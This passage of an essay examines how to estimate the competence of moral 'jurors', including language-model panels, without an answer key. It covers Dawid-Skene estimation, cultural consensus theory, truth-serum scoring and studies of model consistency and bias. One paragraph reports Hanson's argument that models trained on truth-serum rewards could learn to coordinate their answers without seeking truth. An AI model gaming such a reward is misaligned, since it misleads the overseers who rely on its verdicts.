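Applying a jury theorem to a panel requires an estimate of its jurors' competence. That estimate usually comes from scoring the jurors against an answer key, but moral questions have no key that everyone accepts. Doctors face a similar difficulty when several of them examine the same patient and record different findings, because the patient's true condition may never be known. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each examiner's error rate from the pattern of agreement and disagreement alone. Researchers now use methods based on their procedure to combine the answers of crowd workers and language models. One of these methods produced the pooled verdict on the uncle's Xbox trade.

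### Scoring the jurors and the answers together

The procedure starts with a rough guess and improves it.

1. Guess the answers. The usual first guess is the majority's verdict on each case.
2. Score the jurors. Each juror's provisional competence is the rate at which it matches the guessed answers.
3. Reweight the votes. Bayes's theorem turns those scores into a new probability for each answer, so that votes from high-scoring jurors count for more.
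4. Repeat the scoring and reweighting until the figures stop changing.

Suppose models A, B and C judge 1,000 family disputes, half of which involve an immoral act. They are independently right 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time, but nobody knows these figures. All three would typically agree in 510 disputes, while A would dissent alone in 110, B in 150 and C in 230. The table shows the competence the procedure assigns to each model as it runs.

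| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored against the majority | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| After one reweighting | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| After three reweightings | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| When the figures settle | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Measuring jurors against the majority overstates the competence of B and C, because their own votes help to form that majority. Reweighting corrects this but takes about twenty rounds, and Dawid and Skene describe the method as "slow but sure". After reweighting, when A dissents from both of the others, the procedure gives A a 49 percent chance of being right, whereas a plain majority vote would always go against A.

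This example assumes that each model recognises immoral and acceptable acts equally well. Dawid and Skene's version estimates a separate error rate for each true answer, so it can also represent a model that condemns too readily.

The method works because competence affects how often jurors agree. Two jurors agree when both are right or both are wrong. If *d* = 2*p* − 1 is a juror's advantage over a coin, which is 0 for a coin and 1 for a juror who never errs, then

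$$P(i\text{ and }j\text{ agree})=p_ip_j+(1-p_i)(1-p_j)=\tfrac12\,(1+d_id_j).$$

In the example, A and B agree 74 percent of the time, A and C 66 percent, and B and C 62 percent, so the products of their advantages are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, respectively. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of A's advantage, 0.64. We can therefore calculate, without knowing any correct answers, that A's advantage is 0.8 and its competence is 0.9.

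### The mirror image

But 0.64 has two square roots. If A's advantage is −0.8, its competence is 0.1, and the same equations give competences of 0.2 for B and 0.3 for C. These figures fit the votes equally well.

If an act is immoral, a juror who is right 80 percent of the time has a 0.8 chance of voting "immoral". If the act is acceptable, a juror who is wrong 80 percent of the time has the same chance of voting "immoral". In general, reversing every correct answer and swapping each juror's chances of being right and wrong leaves the probability of every possible set of votes unchanged. Adding more cases or jurors therefore would not help distinguish the two situations from the votes alone.

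The procedure seems to avoid the problem only because of its first guess. It estimates the jurors' competence at 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 if it starts from the majority's verdicts, but at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, with every answer reversed, if it starts from the minority's. Starting from the majority assumes that most of the panel does better than chance, the premise Estlund doubted when he described voters in a racist or sexist society.

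Something other than the votes has to break the tie, and the obvious candidate is a handful of cases whose answers seem beyond dispute. If a juror's competence is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2, and the juror judges four of five such cases correctly, the odds are 64 to 1 that their competence is 0.8. A realist can reasonably accept that torturing animals for fun is wrong and use that as a test case.

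Testing jurors on clear cases settles the matter only if their success carries over to disputed ones. According to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, people can plausibly be expected to beat chance on easy moral cases but not on the driving dilemmas of the Moral Machine. Competence may also depend on how a case is worded. Delphi, a model trained on people's judgments of mostly uncontroversial cases, called torturing a cat in secret "cruel" but torturing a cat "okay" if others don't see it.

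Jurors are less likely to be wrong about nearly everything than about one kind of case. A panel might judge quarrels between friends well but quarrels between parents and children badly. A procedure that assigns each juror a single competence for all cases would then treat the panel's agreement as equally trustworthy in both kinds of quarrel.

Shared errors can also make weak jurors look like experts. Suppose A and B always vote alike and are right 60 percent of the time, while C judges independently and is right 80 percent of the time. A and B each agree with C 56 percent of the time. The formula then gives A and B an accuracy of 100 percent and C an accuracy of 56 percent.

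### Recovering what a culture believes

Anthropologists use nearly the same mathematics without supposing that the answers are true. An ethnographer who asks townspeople which diseases are contagious knows neither the town's accepted answers nor which residents know them best. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) proposed a way to estimate both, now called cultural consensus theory. They assume that a single set of answers applies to every informant, that informants answer independently, that each informant's chance of knowing the answer is the same for every question, and that informants guess when they don't know.

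The first test of the method used questions with known answers. Forty-one students answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The method estimated each student's competence from the agreement among their answers alone, and these estimates correlated at 0.93 with estimates from the answer key. It also recovered 39 of the 40 correct answers. With only four of the students, two of them weak, it still recovered 37.

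With all 41 students included, the method got one answer wrong, on a question about the film *Spartacus*. Most students thought its star was called Burton, and the method followed the majority, but the star was Kirk Douglas. The method was nearly certain of its answers in general, so its confidence can be much the same for a popular misconception as for knowledge.

With more than three informants, researchers can test the assumption that there is a single answer key. Nine informants form 36 pairs but have only nine unknown competences, so there may be no set of competences that fits all the agreement rates. Weller asked residents of a Guatemalan town to classify 27 diseases. On whether each disease was contagious, one set of competence scores accounted for 69 percent of the variation in agreement, and the next pattern for only 8 percent. By the town's own standard, the average informant was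 right about 91 percent of the time. On whether each disease needed hot or cold medicines, there were two patterns of about equal strength, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative scores on the leading one. Romney and colleagues concluded that the residents had no shared beliefs about hot and cold medicines, although many writers had assumed that such beliefs were part of Latin American culture.

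Even when the method succeeds, the recovered answers can be false. Seventeen of the 24 informants classified polio as not contagious, although it spreads from person to person. If the informants were about equally reliable, the method gives odds of more than ten billion to one that "not contagious" is the town's answer. The method estimates what the town believes, so this error is no objection to it. According to *Cultural consensus theory*, a later guide, the method recovers "culturally appropriate or correct answers".

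Romney and colleagues break the mirror-image tie by assuming that no one has negative competence. This is nearly true by definition when competence means knowing a culture's shared beliefs, because a belief that most members reject is not shared. It is a substantial assumption about moral truth as realists understand it. Most members of a community can be wrong about whether beating a child is wrong, though hardly about whether most of them disapprove of it. Weller, Romney and Orr applied the theory to views on disciplining children. They measured how closely people's views matched the shared view and used the result to predict which families used corporal punishment.

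### Pooling 42,501 dilemmas

Yuan and colleagues applied these methods to moral verdicts by language models. They took 42,501 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Groups of four or five models, all long outdated, scored how acceptable each act was from 0 to 1. Each model gave separate scores for justice, virtue, duty, total benefit and common sense.

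The method describes each model by two bell curves, cut off at 0 and 1, instead of counting votes. One curve covers the scores the model tends to give acceptable acts, and the other covers the scores it tends to give immoral ones. Like Dawid and Skene's procedure, the method alternates between estimating the curves and estimating which acts are acceptable.

This lets the method correct for a model's habits. GPT-3.5 gave an average score of 0.55 to acts that the pool classed as acceptable and 0.27 to those it classed as immoral. GPT-4o mini was more lenient, with averages of 0.66 and 0.42. Under this method, a score of 0.5 from GPT-3.5 favours "acceptable" by about 2.7 to 1, while the same score from GPT-4o mini favours "immoral" by about 1.6 to 1. The correction is sensible if GPT-3.5 is merely a harsh scorer, but a realist has to allow that its scores may be lower because many of the acts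 were worse than the other models judged.

The starting values break the tie. Yuan and colleagues began by assuming that every model gives acceptable acts a score of about 0.8 and immoral acts about 0.2. This assumes that the models' moral scores point in the right direction, which is easy to overlook because a high score is supposed to mean "acceptable".

The bell curves also explain why the fake model, which scored every act at random, hardly changed the real models' agreement with the pool. Its scores were unrelated to the others', so the method gave them little weight. The method would not give a juror less weight for prejudices that the others share.

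The result is less clear than it looks, because the fake model still matched the pool better than Llama 2 did on duty (50 out of 100, against 38) and on total benefit (47 against 42). The agreement measure, the F1 score, ignores cases that both the model and the pool call immoral, and the researchers had counted a neutral score of 0.5 as "immoral". Low agreement can result from that choice. When they counted neutral scores as "acceptable" instead, Llama 2's agreement on duty rose from 38 to 57, and GPT-3.5's rose from 56 to 78.

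Yuan and colleagues also tried to show that the consensus contained moral knowledge. They trained Llama 2 to match the pool, adjusting only its internal representation of words such as "deontology" and a small added output layer. In the group of four models, its agreement on duty rose from 38 to 59, which they took to suggest that the consensus is coherent. The improvement does suggest that the pooled verdicts follow a pattern a model can learn, but a model could also learn a consistent prejudice in the pool, such as always siding with whoever kept their temper.

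The same test failed when the panel was four versions of Llama. Their scores clustered near the middle, they agreed little with the pool, and training the weakest version to match the pool lowered its agreement from 40 to 38 on duty and from 43 to 39 on total benefit. Yuan and colleagues count this in the method's favour, since it did not invent a consensus where none existed. That is fair, but the procedure still returned a pooled verdict on every dilemma, and a reader would have had to check the fit to learn that those verdicts meant little.

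As an outside check, the pool's verdicts were compared with human judgments of 400 cases, and they matched least well where the cases were unclear. Agreement with people measures moral competence only if people's verdicts make acts right. It is also an imperfect test of whether the models can predict public opinion, because the human judges gave their own opinions. Where people split 60 to 40, a model that always gave the majority view would match a randomly chosen person only 60 percent of the time. Yuan and colleagues claim only "coherence over correctness", which leaves open whether coherence is worth having in a jury.

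### Rewarding honest answers

Votes might reveal more if jurors also said how they expected others to vote. In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) used such predictions to reward honesty on questions whose answers nobody can check. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how common every answer will be. The scoring rule favours answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

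Suppose 30 percent of respondents say that the uncle's trade was immoral, but respondents predicted, on average, that only 20 percent would. Each answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, so "immoral" scores about 0.41. "Acceptable" was far more popular, but its share was 70 percent against a prediction of 80, so it scores about −0.13. Respondents also earn points for accurate predictions.

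People can expect a better score for answering honestly because they treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who sincerely condemns the trade will usually expect more condemnation than someone who approves of it. The average prediction includes the approvers' lower guesses, so the condemner expects "immoral" to be more common than the average prediction. The same reasoning applies to everyone, including people who know they are in the minority. The proof requires a large crowd of ideal reasoners who start from the same background beliefs and update them by Bayes's theorem.

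The "truth" in "truth serum" means sincerity. The serum rewards a sincere racist as much as a sincere egalitarian whose opinion is equally surprising. For a jury, it could therefore support the sincerity condition, but it does not measure competence.

In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen tested the method on seven questions, including whether torture is permissible and when someone is morally responsible. They assigned 706 British participants to four groups. One received a fixed payment, one could earn the truth-serum bonus, and the other two received only part of the treatment, either a similar bonus or the prediction task. In 2021, Schoenegger had found that the truth serum changed answers to four of seven questions. This time, the truth-serum group's answers did not differ significantly from the fixed-payment group's on any of the seven, though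 the difference on a question about modesty was just short of significance. The two moral questions showed some of the smallest differences. Participants may already have been answering honestly, or the bonus may not have influenced them. Schoenegger and Verheyen reserve judgment on whether researchers should adopt the method.

Developers could use the same score to reward models during training, but the models might learn something other than how to find the truth. In *Surprising Popularity*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argued that such schemes favour the truth only when looking for it is the easiest way for people to coordinate their answers. Otherwise, respondents do best by joining the largest group that can settle on a common answer. Hanson recommended isolating respondents and varying the questions to make this coordination harder, but models with similar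 training could coordinate without communicating.

### Answers more popular than expected

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, went further and identified the correct answer as the one that more people gave than respondents had predicted. Most people they asked said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, because it is the state's best-known city. The minority knew that the capital is Harrisburg.

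Their explanation compares two possible worlds. Suppose 60 percent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90 percent if it were. Respondents know roughly how people would vote in each world but not which world they are in, so their predictions fall between 60 and 90 percent. Because Philadelphia is not the capital, the actual yes vote is 60 percent. "No" is therefore more popular than predicted, and this surprisingly popular answer is correct even though it lost the vote.

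Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions with known answers, covering state capitals, trivia, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21 percent fewer errors than majority voting overall, 48 percent fewer on capitals and 14 percent fewer on trivia.

They also proved that votes alone cannot do this, even when combined with each respondent's exact degree of confidence. Any pattern of votes and confidence among ideal reasoners can arise in a situation where one answer is correct and also in a situation where the other is. As with the mirror image, adding respondents does not help. Respondents' predictions of one another's answers supply the missing information, provided that respondents know how opinion would differ if the truth were different.

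It is easy to imagine jurors having that knowledge about a capital city. For the uncle's trade, they would have to know how many people would condemn it if it were wrong and how many would if it were not. A realist can treat this as a question about how well people detect wrongdoing. But if Street is right that moral opinion would have been the same whatever the moral truth, the two numbers are equal and the rule cannot identify the right answer. Any gap between the predicted and actual votes would come from jurors' mistakes about public opinion.

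Such mistakes can favour a bad answer. A reader of Hanson's post gave the example of whether homeopathy cures cancer, where believers know they are a minority but others may not realise how many believers there are. The same can happen with moral questions. If 12 percent of a community think that wives must obey their husbands, and members predict on average that only 5 percent do, the rule selects that view as correct.

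The method can also fail with small panels, because its proof assumes infinitely many respondents. Suppose eight of nine models call the daughter's lie to her father impermissible and expect 5 percent of the panel to disagree. The ninth calls it permissible and expects 20 percent to agree. The average prediction for "permissible" is about 7 percent, but its actual share is 11 percent, so the method selects "permissible" even though only one model chose it.

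According to *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, researchers had usually applied the rule to factual judgments. Prelec and colleagues tested it only on people and asked no moral questions. They recommend it for claims that nobody can verify, such as historical or legal disputes, but note that if the available evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be false.

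### The same figures under different moral theories

These methods return the same numbers whichever view of morality is correct, so the view decides what the numbers measure.

These methods are most useful to conventionalists. If moral truth is a community's shared norm, a method that recovers shared answers has the right target, and ruling out negative competence is reasonable. But the informants need to know the community. Nine models questioned about Portuguese norms may agree because they learned from the same sources, like tourists who read the same guidebook, and their agreement would then show what those sources say.

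Majoritarians should be more careful, because they want to know what is correct from the standpoint of most people, and a rule that lets a surprisingly popular minority answer win can overrule that majority. If each person has their own truth, as in List and Spiekermann's theorem, a single answer key is the wrong model. On questions that divide a community, a minority voter whose votes serve her own ends nine times in ten looks like a juror who is wrong nine times in ten. Dawid and Skene's procedure would treat her votes as evidence for whatever she voted against.

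Realists, and some constructivists and ideal-observer theorists, hold that moral truth does not depend on any community's opinion. On these views, the methods can rank jurors and identify careless ones if the panel mostly tracks the truth, but they cannot show that it does. Evidence that it does must come from moral argument or from cases whose answers are already secure, and it must cover the kind of case in dispute.

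A quasi-realist decides whether high scores show competence or error by making a moral judgment. Dora and Emil could run the same procedure on the same votes and agree about which jurors vote alike. If Dora shares the majority's moral outlook, she will take higher scores to show greater competence, but if Emil rejects that outlook, he can take the highest-scoring juror to be the most reliably mistaken.

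An error theorist can accept that models use the word "immoral" in a regular way, which the procedure will detect. But error theorists hold that no act is immoral, so if "acceptable" means only "not immoral", it is the correct label for every act. Models A, B and C each apply it to half of the 1,000 disputes, so each has a competence of exactly 0.5, whereas the procedure gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

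## What "more reliable" can mean for a model jury

Developers who replace one language model with a panel usually justify the change by saying that a panel is more reliable. That claim is incomplete unless they also say what they are comparing the panel with and what standard decides which verdicts count in its favour.

### More reliable than what?

Suppose a moral question divides a population 60 to 40. A random person holds the majority view 60 percent of the time, and the majority of nine random people holds it 73 percent of the time. A model jury that picks the majority view in 70 percent of such cases is more reliable than one person but less reliable than the majority of nine. It may also be less reliable than its best member, as happened with the nine judges in the earlier experiment when they chose between two labels.

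The right comparison depends on what the panel replaces. The uncle would probably have asked a friend about the Xbox, so his panel should be compared with one person's advice. If a hospital consults a panel instead of its ethics committee, the comparison is with the committee. If a company already uses one model, the comparison is with that model.

Scoring a person and a model against the same majority favours the person if their own vote helped form it. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, three people judged each of 500 short moral cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority of the three in 88 to 89 percent of them. Any two of the people agreed at a similar rate, 88.1 percent, but that isn't comparable with the models' scores because it measures agreement with one other person. At that rate, each person would side with the majority about 94 percent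 of the time on average. A fair test would score the models and a fourth person against the majority of the other three.

### Six standards

Researchers could judge a jury by at least six standards. For each one, the table gives a way to measure it, the views of morality it is compatible with, and a way for a jury to score well and still be bad.

| "More reliable" means | How to measure it | Who can accept it | How a jury could score well and still be bad |
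|---|---|---|---|
| Matching moral truth | Score verdicts on cases whose answers seem secure | Realists, constructivists and ideal-observer theorists; quasi-realists, as a moral judgment about the jury; not error theorists | It does well on clear cases and badly on disputed ones |
| Matching present opinion or experts | Compare verdicts with surveys or with experts' marking schemes | Conventionalists and majoritarians, as a rough guide to moral truth; everyone else, as a fact about people | It copies a prejudice |
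| Matching what people would judge after reflection | Brief people, let them argue, and score the jury against their later answers | Constructivists, ideal-observer theorists and many majoritarians | It copies people's first answers, which few of them change |
| Giving the same verdict again | Repeat or reword the case and count changed verdicts | Everyone, as a requirement; nobody, as sufficient | It calls every act immoral |
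| Coherence across cases | Check whether the verdicts fit one ranking or set of principles | Everyone, as a requirement; nobody, as sufficient | Its principles are coherent and cruel |
| Staying within the range of reasonable answers | Check verdicts and reasons against the bounds of reasonable disagreement | Holders of almost any view, including error theorists who want people to cooperate | It always picks the reasonable answer that favours the same side |

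### Matching an answer

Most researchers choose a standard that needs a reference answer. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them, researchers compared models' judgments with reference answers from crowd workers, experts and other sources. In 28 they tested whether the models judged consistently, and in 10 whether the verdicts were reasonable. Some papers used several methods, so the counts overlap.

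Snoswell and colleagues think this emphasis on reference answers is a mistake. They argue that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, so a researcher who wants a single answer has to combine their judgments. Different methods of combining them give different answers, with no reason to prefer one method over another, and the combined judgments may contradict one another, as the jurors' did in the case of the daughter's lie. They make an exception for extreme cases. Realists can use those to test whether a jury matches moral truth, and so can quasi-realists, who need only a minimal notion of truth.

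Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, measured how much worse models do when people disagree. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum that also supplied the Xbox case, with an average of 32 readers' verdicts on each. They asked models for the same number of verdicts, then compared the share of people who found the act acceptable with the share of model answers that did. The best single models were off by 25 percentage points on average and a panel that mixed the models was off by 22, so the panel was slightly more reliable than any single model at reproducing the split of opinion. The models came close where nearly everyone agreed. Where people divided about evenly, the panel was off by about 30 points, which is worse than tossing a coin for each answer.

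A panel that reports only its majority verdict can't reproduce a split in people's opinions. If people divide evenly, a verdict of either "acceptable" or "immoral" is 50 percentage points away from their opinion. Developers have to decide whether they want the panel to reflect the distribution of opinion or to give a single ruling.

A model jury may give the popular verdict for unusual reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, annotators and models explained why an act was wrong by picking from ten principles, such as harm, honesty and promise-keeping. The study measured the overlap between two judges as the number of principles both picked divided by the number at least one picked. The average overlap was 0.69 for two of the leading models, 0.42 for two people, and 0.35 for a person and a model. These differences could matter in new cases. If a person condemns an act because it broke a promise,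 and a model condemns it as disrespectful, they will disagree about a promise that someone breaks politely. The study compared only stated reasons, though, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict.

Agreement with experts is also hard to interpret. Lazar describes a project in which philosophers wrote detailed marking schemes for moral cases, and the best models earned 60 to 70 percent of the marks. He and a colleague then gave models the same instructions the philosophers had received and asked them to write marking schemes. The models' schemes scored up to 89 percent against the philosophers' schemes. When the two researchers removed ambiguous criteria from the philosophers' schemes, the models' original scores rose significantly, so part of the apparent gap between models and experts had come from how the criteria were worded.

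Constructivists and ideal-observer theorists care less about what people think now than about what they would think after reflection. Goldman's method of polling people after days of debate could supply those later answers, but a jury's overall score against them would be misleading, because if people change their verdict on 15 cases in 100, a jury that copies their first answers still gets 85 right. Only the other 15 show whether the jury can predict how reflection changes people's verdicts, so a useful test would need several hundred cases and participants willing to debate all of them.

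### A steadier verdict can be just as wrong

Researchers without reference answers can still run a panel twice and compare the results. The comparison can reveal random error in the panel's verdicts, but not a bias that affects both runs.

Suppose each juror scores the uncle's trade from 0 (perfectly fine) to 100 (as wrong as an act can be), and suppose a realist is right that it deserves 30. All the jurors learned from texts that treat gifts as final, so their scores centre on 60. The distance between 60 and 30 is their shared bias, *b*. Each juror's score also varies at random around 60, typically by 20 points, and σ stands for that figure. When *N* jurors vary independently, averaging their scores divides the variance, σ², by *N*, because high and low scores cancel out. The bias does not cancel, because every score contains it. The average squared distance between the panel's score and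 the truth is therefore

$$b^{2}+\frac{\sigma^{2}}{N}.$$

The table compares this panel with one that varies just as much but has a bias of only 5 points. The distances are the square roots of the formula's results.

| Jurors | Typical random variation in the panel's score | Typical distance from the truth, bias of 30 | Typical distance from the truth, bias of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 36.1 | 20.6 |
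| 9 | 6.7 | 30.7 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 30.1 | 5.4 |

Going from one juror to 100 makes each panel's score ten times steadier. The panel with the small bias also gets much closer to the truth, while the panel with the large bias gets hardly any closer. Without an answer key, we can measure only the steadiness in the second column, which is the same for both panels.

With yes-or-no verdicts, enlarging a panel can make it more consistent but less accurate. Suppose each juror has a 60 percent chance of calling the trade immoral. Two jurors judging it separately would agree only 52 percent of the time, but the majority verdicts of two separate 101-juror panels would agree 96 percent of the time. These rates are the same whether or not the trade is immoral. If it is acceptable, Condorcet's formula implies that the larger panel is wrong far more often than a single juror.

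Philosophers disagree about what the hidden part is. A conventionalist thinks it is the distance between the jury's score and the community's norms, which a good survey would reveal. A realist thinks it is the distance from the true score, which no survey can reveal. An error theorist thinks there is no true score, so there is only random variation. She can still have a reason to reduce that variation, since two uncles who did the same thing could fairly complain if a panel condemned one and excused the other.

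Asking one model the same question repeatedly often helps little, because its answers have little random variation. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, choose the better answer in each of 419 pairs. A single vote was right 46.3 percent of the time, three votes 47.5 percent and five votes 48.2 percent, so five votes got only eight more pairs right than one. The errors that Qwen3 models made on repeated attempts had a correlation of at least 0.94, so nearly all the error was bias. Models that vary more gain more from repetition, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which had models judge each question 50 times, reports that the gains diminish after about 20 trials.

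A model can also give consistent verdicts while being biased by something irrelevant to the case. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges of other models' answers, collecting about 541,000 judgments. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves on repeated runs, where 1 is perfect, but both favoured answers because of their position. Each answer appeared equally often in both positions, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position half the time, but Qwen 3 8B's choices split about 69 to 31. As Norman and colleagues point out, a judge that always preferred the first answer would have a perfect repeatability score.

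Mixing different models helps only with errors they don't share. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of ten model judges had an average correlation of 0.21, and that the correlation was higher among the most accurate models. When they used the judges to compare AI systems, in up to 28 percent of comparisons one system appeared significantly better only if the analysis ignored the shared errors. Their remedy is to check the judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers. For moral questions, those answers would themselves be moral judgments.

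### The same conflict in other words

Lazar distinguishes consistency (the same output for the same input) from robustness (the same output after a morally irrelevant change). *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, March 2026) tested both on 2,939 Reddit dilemmas. Another model rewrote each dilemma in eleven ways, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 made a total of 129,156 judgments on the results. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict.

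Small edits to a dilemma, such as deleting a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5 percent of verdicts. That is within the models' ordinary inconsistency, since each model changed between 4 and 13 percent of its verdicts when it judged the same text again. Adding a sentence meant to persuade altered 10.8 percent. Retelling the dilemma from a different point of view, such as the third person, altered 24.3 percent. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten dilemmas and found that all preserved the central conflict.

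In one dilemma, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which often made her anxious. Three of the four models originally blamed no one. The researchers then replaced his closing question, which asked whether he was in the wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," and three of the four models blamed him. Overall, verdicts that blamed no one changed most often, 54 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for verdicts that blamed the other party.

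The format of the request mattered at least as much as how the dilemma was told. On 100 unaltered dilemmas, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 percent of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, where developers put a model's standing instructions, changed 22.5 percent. Giving the models only the dilemma, without asking for a verdict, changed 55 percent, and the share of answers that blamed the narrator fell from 38 percent to 9. This last comparison is less certain because another model sorted the free-form replies into five categories, and two people who sorted a sample by hand agreed on only 66 percent of them. A model can also repeat its verdicts consistently and still change them when the format changes. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96 percent of dilemmas, the best result of the four models, but moving its instructions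 changed 39 percent of its verdicts, the worst result.

If each dilemma has one correct verdict, these figures give a minimum error rate even without an answer key. When a model judges two tellings of the same conflict differently, at least one of the verdicts is wrong. So if 24.3 percent of verdicts change, the average error rate across the two tellings must be at least 12 percent. The figures don't give a maximum error rate, because a model that never changes its verdict may always be wrong.

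Other tests have produced similar results. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a survey by Lazar's MINT Lab, cites a study of 20 models in which even the best gave the same answer to different wordings of a dilemma only 60 to 80 percent of the time. Agreement between models doesn't make their verdicts firm either. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) examines moral questions on which at least seven of nine models initially gave the same answer. Nudges towards the benchmark's answer worked about as well as nudges away from it (a ratio of 0.94 to 1). On factual questions with the same level of agreement, the ratio was 1.77 to 1.

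These results are a further reason to vary the wording from juror to juror, since averaging could then cancel much of its effect.

### A ranking that no juror held

Averaging over wordings can also make jurors appear to hold principles they don't. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether models' choices between moral wrongs fit any ranking. A judge who thinks physical harm is worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than sacrilege, should also think physical harm is worse than sacrilege. If the judge instead says sacrilege is worse than physical harm, no ranking of the three fits those choices.

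The researchers used one-sentence descriptions of acts that violate seven principles, including physical care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. For each of the 21 pairs of principles, five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the morally worse act. The researchers repeated this at six levels of severity and in both orders of presentation, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each option instead of sampling answers.

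In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fit a single ranking in the weak sense that the model favoured the higher-ranked wrong at least half the time. Only 8 sets still fit if the model had to favour it at least 90 percent of the time. Reversing the order of presentation also changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

Averaging each model's 12 sets removed the disorder. Four of the five models now had a clear ranking, with violations of physical care as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad, and their rankings of the other principles differed by at most one place. GPT-5.2 and Gemini had identical rankings. But the averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets. An example with three wrongs and invented figures shows how this can happen.

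| | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses harm over disloyalty as worse | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Chooses disloyalty over sacrilege as worse | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Chooses harm over sacrilege as worse | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the original order, the model treats harm as worse than disloyalty, disloyalty as worse than sacrilege, and sacrilege as worse than harm. In the reversed order, the cycle runs the other way. Neither set of judgments forms a ranking, but the averages put harm first, disloyalty second and sacrilege third. This is the reverse of Condorcet's cycle, in which three jurors with consistent rankings produce majority judgments that form a cycle.

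Wasson and colleagues are right to call the shared ranking an artefact of averaging if it is presented as the ranking each model uses, but the averages may still contain information. Presenting pairs in both orders is a standard way to cancel a preference for one position, and four models are unlikely to reach nearly the same ranking by chance. They probably share a weak tendency, but it may be a response to severity rather than a ranking of principles, because people had rated the violations of physical care as more severe than the acts of disloyalty at every level. The researchers also ran the models with their reasoning modes off, and the choices might have been more orderly with them on.

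Lazar asks a related question about sampling. If a model's answers vary between attempts but settle on a clear result over many, is the model incompetent, or is the settled result its "true answer"? For a model jury, that depends on how the developer uses the panel. If the panel always averages over twelve presentations before giving a verdict, the averaged ranking describes what the panel does, even if no juror shares it. But if the developer tests the average and then gives users a single answer from a single prompt, the ranking describes an average that users never see.

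Besides coherence between rankings, Lazar's lab tested whether models respond sensibly when the stakes change. For each of 100 statements, the researchers wrote seven versions in which the feature that made it worth choosing grew steadily stronger, as if a choice saved one life, then ten, then a hundred. They compared every version with 30 other statements and checked whether it won more often as that feature grew. A base model, trained only to predict text, scored 10 percent, and the best models scored between 70 and 80 percent. Lazar expects a coherent agent to score higher. But even a perfect score would show only that an agent's values are coherent, since a juror who consistently ranked people's lives by their wealth could achieve one.

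### The reasonable range

Snoswell and colleagues suggest judging models by the standard that people in pluralistic societies apply to one another, which is whether they are reasonable. Following Rawls, they describe a reasonable agent as one that

- reaches verdicts within an acceptable range,
- can justify them with adequate reasons,
- judges morally similar situations alike, and
- makes reasonable mistakes.

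Their main argument is that such an agent helps people cooperate when they don't have access to the moral truth. Others can predict how it will respond to different reasons and trust it to honour the ones it has accepted. If its mistakes are reasonable, people can anticipate them and take precautions. Justifying a verdict to someone who disagrees with it is also a way of respecting that person. None of this requires a view about whether moral facts exist, which is an advantage because researchers disagree on that question.

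By this standard, majority voting can make a jury more reliable. Suppose only one verdict on a case is reasonable, and each juror independently gives the unreasonable one 5 percent of the time. A majority of nine jurors will then give the unreasonable verdict about once in 30,000 cases. Voting is good at removing rare, independent lapses, which is useful even to someone who thinks there are no moral truths, but it does not remove an unreasonable verdict that the jurors share.

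The first objection is that someone has to draw the range of acceptable verdicts, and drawing it is a moral judgment. If the range is whatever a society currently accepts, it would once have included support for slavery and excluded opposition to it. A realist will add that the true answer to some present question may also lie outside the range. Snoswell and colleagues do not draw the range. They count ten papers that test whether verdicts fall within acceptable bounds, but later call this part of their proposal "still untouched".

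The range is also least informative in the cases that most need a jury, because when both verdicts are reasonable, a coin flip always gives a reasonable one. In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu tested models on such choices, including whether a company with money for only one project should spend it on workers' safety or on reducing pollution. People divide roughly evenly on these. The four models, tested 15 times each in 2025, rated them as much harder than choices between a moral value and profit, yet chose with more certainty than people do. Majority voting would make such a preference look even firmer, although nothing about the case supports one option over the other.

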